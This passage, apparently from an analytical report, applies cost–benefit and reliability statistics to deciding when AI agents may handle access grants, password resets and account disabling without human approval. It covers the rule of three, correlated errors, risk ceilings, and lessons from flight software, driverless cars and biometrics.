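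Lonkar derives the same rule, but without monitoring, for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If q is the probability that the software read a field correctly and r is the error rate that remains after review, review is worthwhile when c + rL < (1 − q)L. Lonkar's paper is theoretical, so it supports the logic of the rule but gives no measured values for the quantities in it.

The hardest rate to measure is usually h, which depends on both the agent and the reviewer. A reviewer who is careful when working alone may approve an agent's confident recommendation without checking it properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the items awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. Lonkar would also count the correct answers that reviewers needlessly change, since review can introduce errors too.

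If reviewers approve whatever the agent proposes, h equals a, and the rule favours removing approval however large the loss. That is true as far as it goes, because a review that catches nothing wastes $6. But the company could also make the review work. Suppose L is $10,000 and a careful review costs $20 but cuts wrong grants from 0.6% to 0.1%:

| Arrangement | Review or monitoring | Expected loss | Total per request |
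|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | $1 | $60 | $61 |
| Approval without looking | $6 | $60 | $66 |
| Careful approval | $20 | $10 | $30 |

A company that compares only the first two rows will remove approval and pay twice as much as it needs to. Because reviewers often approve nearly everything, this is probably the easiest way to misuse the rule.

### Adding wrong refusals and delay

Approval also prevents some wrong refusals, and it makes people wait. Let a′ and h′ be the rates of wrong refusals without and with approval, R the average loss from a wrong refusal, and d the average cost per request of waiting for a person. Removing approval now pays when:

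L(a − h) + R(a′ − h′) < c − m + d

In the running example, a is 0.6%, h is 0.2% and a′ is 0.4%. Suppose h′ is 0.1%, L is $2,000 and R is $100. The extra wrong grants cost $8 per request and the extra wrong refusals 30 cents. Together they cost more than the $5 saved on review, so approval seems worth keeping. But if applicants lose an average of $4 worth of work while they wait, removing approval saves $9 and is cheaper. A company that records its reviewers' time but not its applicants' would therefore keep approval when it should remove it.

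Delay matters much more for suspicious sign-ins. Suppose five alerts in 100 involve a real intruder, approval takes an hour, and an intruder does $1,000 of damage in that hour. Waiting costs $50 per alert on average. Suppose also that wrongly disabling an employee's account costs $300, and that the agent misses no more intruders than a person would. The agent can then wrongly disable up to 18 more accounts per 100 alerts than a person would before requiring approval becomes cheaper (55 / 300 ≈ 18%). For the account that runs the payroll, where a wrong refusal might cost $30,000, the same calculation allows about one extra error per 550 alerts.

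The two losses also determine how cautious an agent should be when it is unsure. If p is the probability that a request is improper, refusing is cheaper than granting when p is above R / (L + R). *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses a general form of this threshold. With R at $100 and L at $2,000, the agent should refuse any request with more than about a 5% chance of being improper. It would then refuse many requests that are probably fine, so passing them to a person may be cheaper.

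Approval therefore needn't be all or nothing. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that if reviewers have time for only a fixed number of cases, they should take those where review saves the most, and that each additional case saves no more than the one before. The first hours of review are the most valuable, and cutting the last ones may lose little of the benefit.

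A separate reason to keep some review is that L can rise as the agent decides more. Microsoft's withdrawn Access Review Agent took account of how closely a user resembled others with the same access, so one wrong grant could make the next look normal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models errors that build on one another. In slightly different notation, if s is the share of actions without review, r the cost of a review, H the harm from an unreviewed action and β the strength of the build-up, the average cost per action is:

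(1 − s)r + sH(1 + βs)

If β is zero, the cheapest choice is to review everything or nothing, depending on whether H is larger than r. If errors build up and H is below r, the cheapest share of actions to leave to the agent is s = (r − H) / (2βH), provided this is no more than 1. In the book's example, H is a third of r and the best share is 78%, so people review about a fifth of actions. This implies that β is about 1.3, and full autonomy would then cost only 3% more. The argument for partial review is stronger where errors spread faster, as they would if the agent could grant privileged access.

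### Losses that an average hides

L is the least reliable number in the rule. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 wrong grants cost $100 each to find and withdraw, while the remaining one lets in an intruder who does $5 million of damage. The average loss is about $5,100, so the company should tolerate roughly one extra wrong grant in 1,000. But if it has examined only 200 past wrong grants, there is an 82% chance that all of them cost $100. In that case, it would set L at $100 and tolerate one extra wrong grant in 20, about 50 times too many.

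Recorded cyber losses have this shape. In the database behind *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), the mean loss was about 160 times the median and higher than 90% of the individual losses. About 5% of losses exceeded $10 million, and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. For some types of risk the mean may be infinite, in which case the average would never stabilize, however many cases a company collected.

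Even a large sample of breaches gives only a rough estimate of the mean loss. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports on 719 malicious data breaches whose mean loss was 47 times the median. The standard deviation was 7.5 times the mean, so the usual 95% margin of error is about 55% either way. The top of that range is more than three times the bottom, and the tolerable error rate would vary just as much. Even this margin is too narrow for such skewed data. A company also can't use the mean breach loss as L, because most wrong grants never lead to a breach. It would have to multiply the cost of a breach by the chance that a wrong grant causes one, and it rarely knows that chance well.

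Even an accurate average may be the wrong guide when the person deciding doesn't bear the loss. The cleaning-products company Clorox is suing the IT company Cognizant over a 2023 cyberattack, alleging that Cognizant's help-desk staff reset passwords and second authentication factors for callers without checking who they were. Clorox is claiming $49 million for remedial costs and hundreds of millions for interrupted business, according to SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack*. Cognizant says it provided a narrow help-desk service, performed it reasonably and did not manage Clorox's security. A California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit continue, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*.

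The allegations concern people, but an agent on the same help desk would create the same conflict of interest. Suppose a wrong password reset costs $50,000 on average, and the contractor's liability is limited to 1% of that. Skipping human approval saves the contractor $5 a call. Its L is $500, so it would accept one extra wrong reset in 100, while its client could accept only one in 10,000. L should therefore include everyone's losses. The US standards agency NIST notes in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) that an authentication error typically puts several parties at risk, including users who may not understand or control the risk.

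Some duties don't belong in the calculation. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone, as when Ines may approve suppliers or pay them but not both. European Union law addresses this for financial firms. A recital to Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, published on EUR-Lex, says firms should ensure separation when they assign technology roles. Article 21, reproduced in Springlex's *RTS on ICT risk management framework* (2024), requires an access policy that prevents combinations of rights that someone could use to get around controls.

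Article 21 sets no error rate, and an isolated mistake doesn't necessarily breach it. But a bank could hardly defend a plan to let an agent break the policy once in 10,000 requests because review costs too much. It would do better to list the forbidden combinations and have ordinary software block them, whatever the agent decides.

### Expected loss against a fixed ceiling

The break-even rule is a form of expected-loss reasoning, in which the best arrangement is the one with the lowest average cost. The alternative is to set a maximum tolerable harm and never exceed it, no matter how much money exceeding it would save.

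Expected-loss reasoning counts everything on one scale, including wrong refusals, delay and the reviewers' own mistakes. If the company sets a ceiling only on wrong grants, it can easily meet even a strict one by refusing nearly everyone. For mailing lists, a ceiling of one error in 10,000 would also make the company spend far more on review than the errors could cost. To calculate expected loss, the company must also write down its assumptions, so others can challenge them.

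The case for a ceiling is clearest when a single loss could ruin the company. Suppose it handles 100,000 password resets a year, and one wrong reset in 100 leads to a $5 million loss while the others cost little. The average loss per wrong reset, L, is then $50,000. If the company saves $5 in review per reset, it breaks even at one extra wrong reset in 10,000. At that rate, it would have ten extra wrong resets a year and, on average, one $5 million loss every ten years. It would save $500,000 a year and expect to lose the same amount. But if it couldn't survive a $5 million loss, it would have a 63% chance of going under within ten years. It might decide to keep the chance of such a loss below 1% a year, which would allow only about one wrong reset a year, or one in 100,000.

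NIST requires biometric checks, such as fingerprint and face recognition, to wrongly match an impostor no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They must meet this limit for every demographic group, so good results for one group can't make up for bad results in another. NIST only recommends that checks fail to recognise the right person less than 5% of the time. This limit is 500 times as high because a person who isn't recognised can often try again or sign in another way. The false-match limit covers only impostors who make no special effort. NIST says the false-match rate doesn't account for active impersonation, so it also requires the user to have a physical device.

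A ceiling can be arbitrary, and a ceiling on the error rate doesn't account for the number of decisions. At one wrong grant per 10,000 decisions, a company that makes 10,000 decisions a year would average one wrong grant a year, while a company that makes a million would average 100. Limiting yearly harm instead, as in the password example, avoids this second problem. A ceiling can also become a target, so that nobody looks for easy improvements once the agent has met it.

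Industrial safety has a method that combines the two approaches. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written by Britain's workplace safety regulator for sites with major accident hazards, traces it to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Engineers usually define an unacceptable region of risk, a broadly acceptable region and a tolerable region in between, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. A risk in the middle region is below the ceiling, but it is tolerable only if the operator has also made it as low as reasonably practicable.

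Lonkar and Chatrath et al. both propose something similar for AI. Lonkar would allow automatic processing only if the upper bound for every critical type of error is below a limit chosen in advance. Average scores may then be used to rank the systems that pass, but not to approve one that fails. Chatrath et al. look for the cheapest form of oversight that meets a minimum success rate. Their 76% target would be too low for most identity decisions, and a success rate counts harmless and disastrous errors equally. They do offer an optional limit on tail risk, such as the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

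For identity decisions, a company should set the ceiling first and use the break-even rule below it. Either may be stricter. If the company in the password example handled only 500 resets a year, the ceiling would allow one wrong reset in 500, while the break-even rule would still allow only one extra in 10,000. The ceiling also applies to a, the agent's whole error rate, not just to its excess over h. If people's error rate already exceeds the ceiling, keeping them in charge doesn't make the process safe, and the company has to change the check itself, for example by calling employees back on a known number.

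### Tolerable error rates by decision class

The figures below are illustrative and use invented losses. Each rate assumes that removing approval saves $5 per decision. The two rows on disabling accounts add $50 for the cost of waiting. A company would replace the losses with its own and then apply any ceiling.

| Decision class | Error and average loss | What a person can undo | Tolerable extra errors |
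|---|---|---|---|
| Mailing-list access | Wrong grant, $50 | Nearly everything | 1 in 10 |
| Access to an ordinary business application | Wrong grant, $500 | The access, but not any copying of data | 1 in 100 |
| Keeping an old right in an access review | Wrong grant, $5,000 | The access, once somebody notices | 1 in 1,000 |
| Password reset by phone | Wrong grant, $50,000 | Little, once an impostor is in | 1 in 10,000 |
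| Privileged access | Wrong grant, $500,000 | Little, since the holder may have granted more access | 1 in 100,000 |
| Loosening the sign-in policy for everyone | Wrong grant, $5 million | The policy, but not any intrusion | 1 in 1 million |
| Disabling an employee's account after an alert | Wrong refusal, $300 | Nearly everything, within minutes | 18 in 100 |
| Disabling the payroll program's account | Wrong refusal, $30,000 | The account, but not a missed payday | 1 in 550 |
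| Granting rights that break separation of duties | Wrong grant, no price | Not relevant | None by design |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* divides decisions in much the same way. It would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and require human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, novel or taken with low confidence. But reversibility limits the loss only if someone notices the error in time. Removing an old access right takes a minute, but if nobody reviews it until next year, an intruder has a year to use it.

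At these rates, the policy for mailing lists is very unlikely to go wrong, but an agent would need a huge number of error-free test decisions to qualify for privileged access. The company may find it easier to lower L than to prove that a is tiny. If technical limits on what a new administrator can do cut the average loss from $500,000 to $50,000, the tolerable rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 with no change to the agent.

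## How many decisions it takes to bound a rare error

With the illustrative losses above, an agent could take over privileged access decisions only if it made no more than about one extra wrong grant in 100,000 requests. Suppose it decides 3,000 such requests in a test and matches the reference decision every time. Its measured error rate is zero, but its true error rate could be higher. The company needs the upper bound, which is the highest error rate still compatible with the test result.

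If the agent gets a share p of requests wrong, and its decisions are independent of one another, its chance of getting n in a row right is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05. For 3,000 error-free decisions, the bound is 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the tolerable rate for privileged access. The last column below assumes the company receives 200 privileged requests a month.

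| Upper bound | Error-free decisions needed | Time at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 12.5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 125 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,250 years |

The 95% describes the test, and an agent can still pass by luck. An agent that makes one error in 1,000 decisions on average will get through 3,000 without a mistake about one time in 20. If a company tests 20 versions of such an agent, each on a fresh sample, it should expect about one to pass.

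Measures of AI capability don't help with errors this rare. Some give the length of task a model completes 50% or 80% of the time. A model that succeeds 80% of the time fails once in five attempts, 2,000 times as often as an agent that fails once in 10,000. Two models with the same task length at 80% can also have very different rates of rare failure.

### When the test finds an error

With one error in the test, the bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05, or about 4.7/n. Each further error raises the bound.

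| Errors found | Upper bound | Decisions needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Extending a planned 3,000-decision test to 4,740 after finding one error gives the agent a second chance to pass if it makes no more errors. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

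Good agents will also often fail a test that requires 3,000 decisions without an error. An agent that makes one error in 2,000 decisions has half the error rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of passing. For a 90% chance, its true error rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000. A company that wants a fair chance of approving a merely adequate agent therefore needs a much larger test that allows some errors.

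### Errors that come in batches

All these figures assume independent decisions, which is optimistic for an agent that uses the same model and instructions every time. Suppose 30 people, during a reorganisation, request membership of a group with a harmless-sounding name that gives its members control of the payment system. If the name misleads the agent once, it will probably mislead it again, and the company could get 30 wrong grants from a single misunderstanding.

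Survey statisticians account for correlated errors with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions in a batch and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same batch. When errors are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second decision in a batch is wrong, given that the first one is. With batches of 30 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so 3,000 decisions carry about as much information as 3,000 / 3.9 ≈ 770 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate after an error-free test rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 260.

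The figure of 770 is approximate because the design effect measures how much clustering widens the uncertainty of an estimated rate, and an error-free test has no errors to cluster. The beta-binomial, a common statistical model of clustering, gives about 1,360 for the same test. Both figures give a looser bound than the rule of three does.

The tester can't estimate the correlation from an error-free test, because an agent whose errors are scattered and one whose errors come 30 at a time would have the same record of 3,000 correct decisions. The tester could use the correlation from an easier decision class in which the agent does make mistakes, but would have to assume that its errors cluster the same way in both. A more cautious approach is to count each batch as one trial, which gives 100 trials and an upper bound of 3%. Taking only a few requests from each team, system and type of access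 also helps, since 3,000 varied requests provide more information than 100 requests repeated 30 times with different names.

### Lessons from aircraft and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. Software that just meets this limit would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers would need more than a million years to accumulate that many hours with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

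Butler and Finelli noted an exception that seems to fit identity decisions. Testing takes much less time if a system receives inputs slowly in use but testers can supply them quickly. In their most favourable example, a system that gets one input a month and handles it in a tenth of a second needs only 16 days of testing. An agent that takes ten seconds over a privileged request could decide 300,000 of them in 35 days of testing, although the company would take 125 years to receive that many.

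The company lacks 300,000 realistic requests with trustworthy answers. If two experts each spent five minutes on every request, producing the answers would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work for one person. Butler and Finelli had the same reservation, that testers must also find out whether each output is right. Looking back at their own work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but wrote that the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the "oracle", meaning whatever supplies the correct answers. If one reference decision in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect agent will appear to make 300 errors in 300,000 decisions. Experts can recheck such disagreements, but this won't reveal cases in which an agent and the reference made the same mistake.

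A company that fixes each error and projects the improvement forward will still need a very long test to show that errors are rare. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) illustrates this with data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that often cause errors show up early and get fixed, which leaves the ones that rarely do. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. An agent whose instructions improve after every mistake will probably follow the same pattern, with rapid gains at first and then a long wait for the remaining errors to appear.

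Another shortcut is to have a second agent check the first, but the pair will fail more often than their separate error rates suggest if both find the same requests hard. Suppose each agent lets through one improper request in every 1,000 requests. If their errors were independent, the two together would let through only one in a million. Now suppose that 1% of requests are hard, and that each agent independently gets a tenth of those wrong and none of the others. Each still has an error rate of 1 in 1,000, but both will be wrong on one request in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini use this variation in difficulty to explain why even separately written programs fail together. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would.

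Testing can't easily justify the assumption of independence either. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. After 100 years of testing, engineers would most likely have seen no joint failure and might conclude that the programs were independent. They would then expect joint failures to be about 1,000 times rarer than they are. There is even more reason to expect shared errors from two agents built on the same language model, or on models with similar training data.

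In the best-known modern case, Kalra and Paddock asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as people. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the same formula the cars would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far, the same time the company above would need to bound its error rate at 1 in 10,000.

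Showing that the cars were better than people would take far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, 11 billion miles would give an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Their formula also applies to an agent. If reviewers make 1 wrong grant per 1,000 requests and the agent makes 0.8 per 1,000, the company needs about 124,000 decisions, or more than 50 years of privileged requests. Even that figure assumes the company knows the reviewers' error rate exactly.

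Ten years later, one fleet has come close to the smaller figure. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of their minimum. The company's earlier figures, for 220.6 million miles up to March, support a stronger conclusion about crashes with a serious or fatal injury, which are less rare. Waymo put its rate of these crashes 94% below the human benchmark, which works out at roughly three crashes where people would have had 50. Three crashes over that distance give an upper bound of about 0.035 per million miles, far below the benchmark of 0.23. But Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, so the comparison doesn't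 isolate deaths. Analysts have raised another limitation, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Waymo gathered this evidence by letting the cars drive alone, so it came too late to justify the first driverless trips. An identity agent can avoid that problem by running in shadow mode, where it decides real requests without carrying anything out. A single company would struggle to collect enough decisions this way, but a vendor with 1,000 customers, each receiving 200 privileged requests a month, would see three million in 15 months. The bound from the pooled requests would apply to an average customer, though, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same software can be much less reliable at one site than at another. A company with unusual job titles or a badly kept directory couldn't assume that the average applied to it.

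### Getting by with fewer decisions

Several methods reduce the number of decisions a test needs, and each replaces some of the missing data with an assumption. The most promising is oversampling, which means testing the agent on a higher share of dangerous cases than it would normally meet. Only improper requests can lead to wrong grants. If 3% of requests are improper, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 90 of them. A tester who collects 90 improper requests and sees the agent refuse every one can bound the share it lets through at about 3.3%. Since only 3% of all requests are improper, these 90 cases give the same bound on wrong grants, 1 in 1,000 decisions, as 3,000 random ones.

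This works only if the company knows that 3% of requests are improper and the 90 are typical of them. Past refusals are easy to collect, but they are only the improper requests that reviewers noticed, and the subtler ones they missed may be harder for the agent too. If the company can get a fair sample only by having experts judge randomly chosen requests, they will have to judge about 3,000 to find the 90, which eliminates the saving.

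Oversampling requests that carry a warning sign can even loosen the bound on the overall error rate. Suppose a tenth of requests come from contractors, and the tester considers these risky. She tests 1,000 requests from contractors and 1,000 from employees, and the agent makes no mistakes. The upper bound on the error rate for employees' requests is 0.3%, and these are nine tenths of all requests, so the agent's overall error rate could be as high as 0.27%. A random sample of 2,000 would have given a bound of 0.15%. The extra contractor cases help only if errors on employees' requests are impossible or do little harm. If contractors' requests are more dangerous, it is better to make them a separate decision class with its own bound.

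With constructed test cases, the tester doesn't have to search for improper requests, because the tester writes each request and decides in advance what is wrong with it. Such cases are good at finding errors. But to estimate the error rate on real requests, the tester must know how often each kind of case occurs and assume that the invented cases mislead the agent as often as real ones do. Similar cases also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If a program makes 30,000 cases by filling names into 100 templates, and results within each template have a correlation of 0.1, the cases provide as much information as fewer than 1,000 independent cases.

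An engineer can test a bridge under more weight than it will ever carry and infer that it will hold under less. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software generally has no comparable measure of stress, so they regard stress tests mainly as a way to find faults. An agent that refuses 500 devious requests may still misread an ordinary-looking one and approve it.

### Counting what the company already believes

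Bayesian inference combines test results with prior evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show how little a test adds without that evidence. An observer who starts with no information about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for a period without failing, can expect only an even chance that it will run for another period of the same length without failing. For that observer, an agent that has just made 3,000 decisions without an error has a 50% chance of making at least one error in the next 3,000.

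Strong prior evidence can shorten the test, but people may overstate it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from an expert's claim about a system and the remaining uncertainty about it. They expect safety arguments to keep relying on expert judgement because such claims are rarely certain. In conservative Bayesian inference, experts give only a limited statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the error rate is at most 1 in 100,000", and the analyst fills in everything they leave open as pessimistically as possible.

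Let c be the experts' confidence that the error rate is at most e, and let B be the limit the company wants to meet. The pessimistic reading is that the rate is exactly e if the experts are right and just above B if they are wrong. After n decisions without an error, the company's confidence that the agent meets the limit is at least:

c(1 − e)^n / [c(1 − e)^n + (1 − c)(1 − B)^n]

If the limit is 1 error in 10,000 decisions and experts are 90% confident that the agent's error rate is at most 1 in 100,000, about 8,300 error-free decisions raise the company's confidence that the agent meets the limit to 95%. Without the prior evidence, it would need 30,000. If the experts are 80% confident, the test needs about 17,300 decisions, and if they are 50% confident, it needs 32,700, so the prior evidence saves nothing.

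The saving therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. A vendor might argue that its last five agents all met the limit. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer with no other information, in which n successes in n attempts imply a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. After five successes, that is 6/7, or 86%. Even this assumes that the new agent is comparable to the old ones and that those five met the limit, which would have taken 30,000 error-free decisions per agent to confirm. Under British nuclear guidance from the period, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

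### Proving that a rule blocks an error

For some errors, the company doesn't need statistics. Once ordinary software blocks the combinations of rights that separation of duties forbids, the company doesn't need to know how often the agent proposes them. For example, 400 access rights form only 79,800 pairs, so a program can check that the software blocks every forbidden pair.

This proof also assumes that the list of forbidden pairs is complete, that the software recognises when two accounts belong to the same person, and that the agent has no other way to grant access. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof can contain mistakes and that it applies to a formal description of a system, which may differ from the system itself. In their 2011 article, they complain that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Still, a person can examine a short rule and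 a list of pairs in an afternoon, which is impossible with a language model.

The proof covers only the errors the rule describes, so it can't show whether Ines needs access to a particular customer file. The company should use such rules to remove the worst errors from the test, then measure the rest with its limited supply of reference decisions.

### Why fingerprints are easier to test

Biometric matching is an identity check with an established way of measuring rare errors. NIST limits false matches to one in 10,000. To support that limit, the rule of three requires 30,000 independent comparisons between different people with no matches, and another 30,000 for each demographic group.

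Biometric testers also use a rule of 30 for estimating an error rate instead of merely bounding it. Once they have seen 30 errors, they can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. The number comes from the same formula that Kalra and Paddock use for deaths on the road:

errors needed = (z / δ)² = (1.645 / 0.3)² ≈ 30

Here z is the multiplier for 90% confidence and δ is the acceptable margin of error. At a false-match rate of one in 10,000, the tester needs about 300,000 comparisons to collect 30 errors.

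Such numbers are manageable because the tester knows whose finger made each print. One thousand volunteers form 499,500 pairs of different people, and a computer can compare them all without anyone judging the results. The pairs aren't independent, since each volunteer appears in 999 of them and an unusual fingerprint could cause several false matches. The tester therefore can't divide three by 499,500 to bound the error rate, but recruiting more volunteers is a practical remedy.

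Access decisions rarely have these advantages. Experts may disagree about whether a clerk needs a certain right, whereas whether two fingerprints come from the same person is a matter of fact. Pairing people with rights at random also produces mostly absurd requests, such as an accounts clerk asking to administer the factory's robots. Refusing half a million of those shows very little about how an agent handles the plausible requests that cause real trouble. The correct decision also depends on the person's role, their existing access and the current policy, so a tester can't reuse a request for years the way they could a fingerprint.

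Password resets come closest to the biometric case because volunteers could call the help desk as themselves or as a colleague, and the tester would always know the right answer. With enough volunteers, a company could measure how often a casual impostor fools the agent. The test would not measure how often the agent is fooled by a criminal who has studied the employee's job, manager's name and last four payroll digits.

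## Letting the agent act only when it is confident

An agent that makes too many mistakes to handle a whole decision class may still be reliable on its easier cases. In selective decision-making, the agent gives each decision a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. If the score is above the company's threshold, software carries out the decision. Otherwise the case goes to a person. Coverage, the share of decisions the agent makes itself, falls as the threshold rises.

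Take the earlier agent that decided 10,000 access requests and proposed 9,720 grants, 60 of them wrong. Suppose the tester counts how many grants would have gone through automatically at different thresholds:

| Threshold | Automatic grants | Wrong grants among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,720 | 60 | 1 in 162 |
| 0.90 | 9,000 | 27 | 1 in 333 |
| 0.99 | 7,000 | 7 | 1 in 1,000 |
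| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 500 |

A risk-coverage curve plots risk, the error rate among the cases the agent decides itself, against coverage. A confidence threshold of 0.99 stops 53 of the 60 wrong grants and sends people 2,720 proposals to check. Raising it to 0.999 sends them another 6,000, only five of which are wrong. The error rate then rises, because the agent was extremely confident about the other two mistakes and now decides far fewer cases.

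Two agents with the same overall accuracy can have very different curves, which is why the agents in the medical-records test by Chatrath and colleagues needed different amounts of review. Grants and refusals also need separate thresholds, since a wrong grant and a wrong refusal rarely do the same amount of harm.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that 90% of the decisions scored 0.9 are correct. A company needs calibrated scores if it derives its threshold from costs. Suppose a wrong grant costs $2,000, skipping review saves $5, and a reviewer would catch every improper request. Automating a grant is then cheaper than reviewing it if its chance of being wrong is below 5 / 2,000, or 0.25%, which puts the threshold at 0.9975. But if 3% of the grants with that score are wrong, automating each one saves $5 in review and loses an average of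 $60 to errors.

Testers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error. They group decisions by score, take the gap between the average score and the share of correct decisions in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. Suppose 800 decisions have an average score of 0.99 and 97% are correct, while another 200 have an average score of 0.80 and 60% are correct:

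expected calibration error = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056

Most of this error comes from the 200 doubtful decisions, which would go to a person anyway. The two-point gap among the confident decisions adds little to the total, but it means the agent makes 24 errors instead of the eight expected from its scores. A company should therefore check calibration just above its threshold instead of relying on the average.

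A confidence threshold is useless if every decision gets the same score, even if the scores are well calibrated. An agent that is right on 99% of 10,000 decisions and scores each one 0.99 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its 100 mistakes from its 9,900 correct decisions. AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

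Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. If grants scored 0.99 are right 97% of the time, the company can relabel them 0.97. But relabelling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't help an agent that is as sure of its mistakes as of its correct decisions.

### Where the scores come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the agent has to answer "grant" or "refuse", software can read the probability of the word it chose. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as the only confidence signal built into how the model works, since testers have to elicit or interpret the others. But *CALIBER* (2026) points out that it measures how likely the tokens are, not how likely the answer is to be correct. Once an agent has written a paragraph arguing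 that Ines needs the payment system, "grant" is almost certain to come next, even if the argument is weak.

Token probabilities can be even more misleading when the agent writes a whole command. A common score for longer text is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses as a baseline. Suppose a command to disable an account has 40 tokens. The agent gives 39 of them a probability of 99.9%, but gives the one that identifies the account only 50%. The geometric mean is about 98%, although the agent is as likely as not to disable the wrong account.

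Changing the model can also make the confidence signal useless. Groschupp and colleagues compared each model's token-based confidence with the share of participants who had made the same decision, across all 111 phone-permission tasks. The correlation was 0.51 for GPT-4o and −0.02 for GPT-4.1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. GPT-4.1's scores were less informative even though it agreed with the majority more often, on 86% of tasks compared with 80%. Its confidence averaged 96.7%, which left little room for the scores to indicate doubt. Token probabilities were not available for GPT-5. Even the 0.51 correlation only shows that confidence tracked agreement with participants, whose choices may be wrong.

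Any model can be asked how sure it is, but the answers tend to be too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when asked for a percentage, small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters claim near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Position* (2026) cites research showing that models are often systematically overconfident and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can make this worse. *Binary Agreement* cites a finding that, for models trained this way, stated confidence usually performs worse than token probabilities.

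Other comparisons have favoured stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) partly attributes the disagreement to the method of comparison, which can change which signal looks better even when the answers are the same. A company therefore can't settle the question from the literature and has to compare the signals on its own decisions.

The two signals can also be combined. Suppose a model is about to write the first decimal digit of its confidence, with a 60% probability of writing 9 and a 40% probability of writing 5. Its written answer would probably be 0.9. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead averages over the possible digits, using the midpoint of each digit's range, which gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79. This score reflects the 40% probability of a 5, which the written answer leaves out. But it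 can never exceed 0.95, so it can't be used to distinguish an error rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000 unless someone rescales it.

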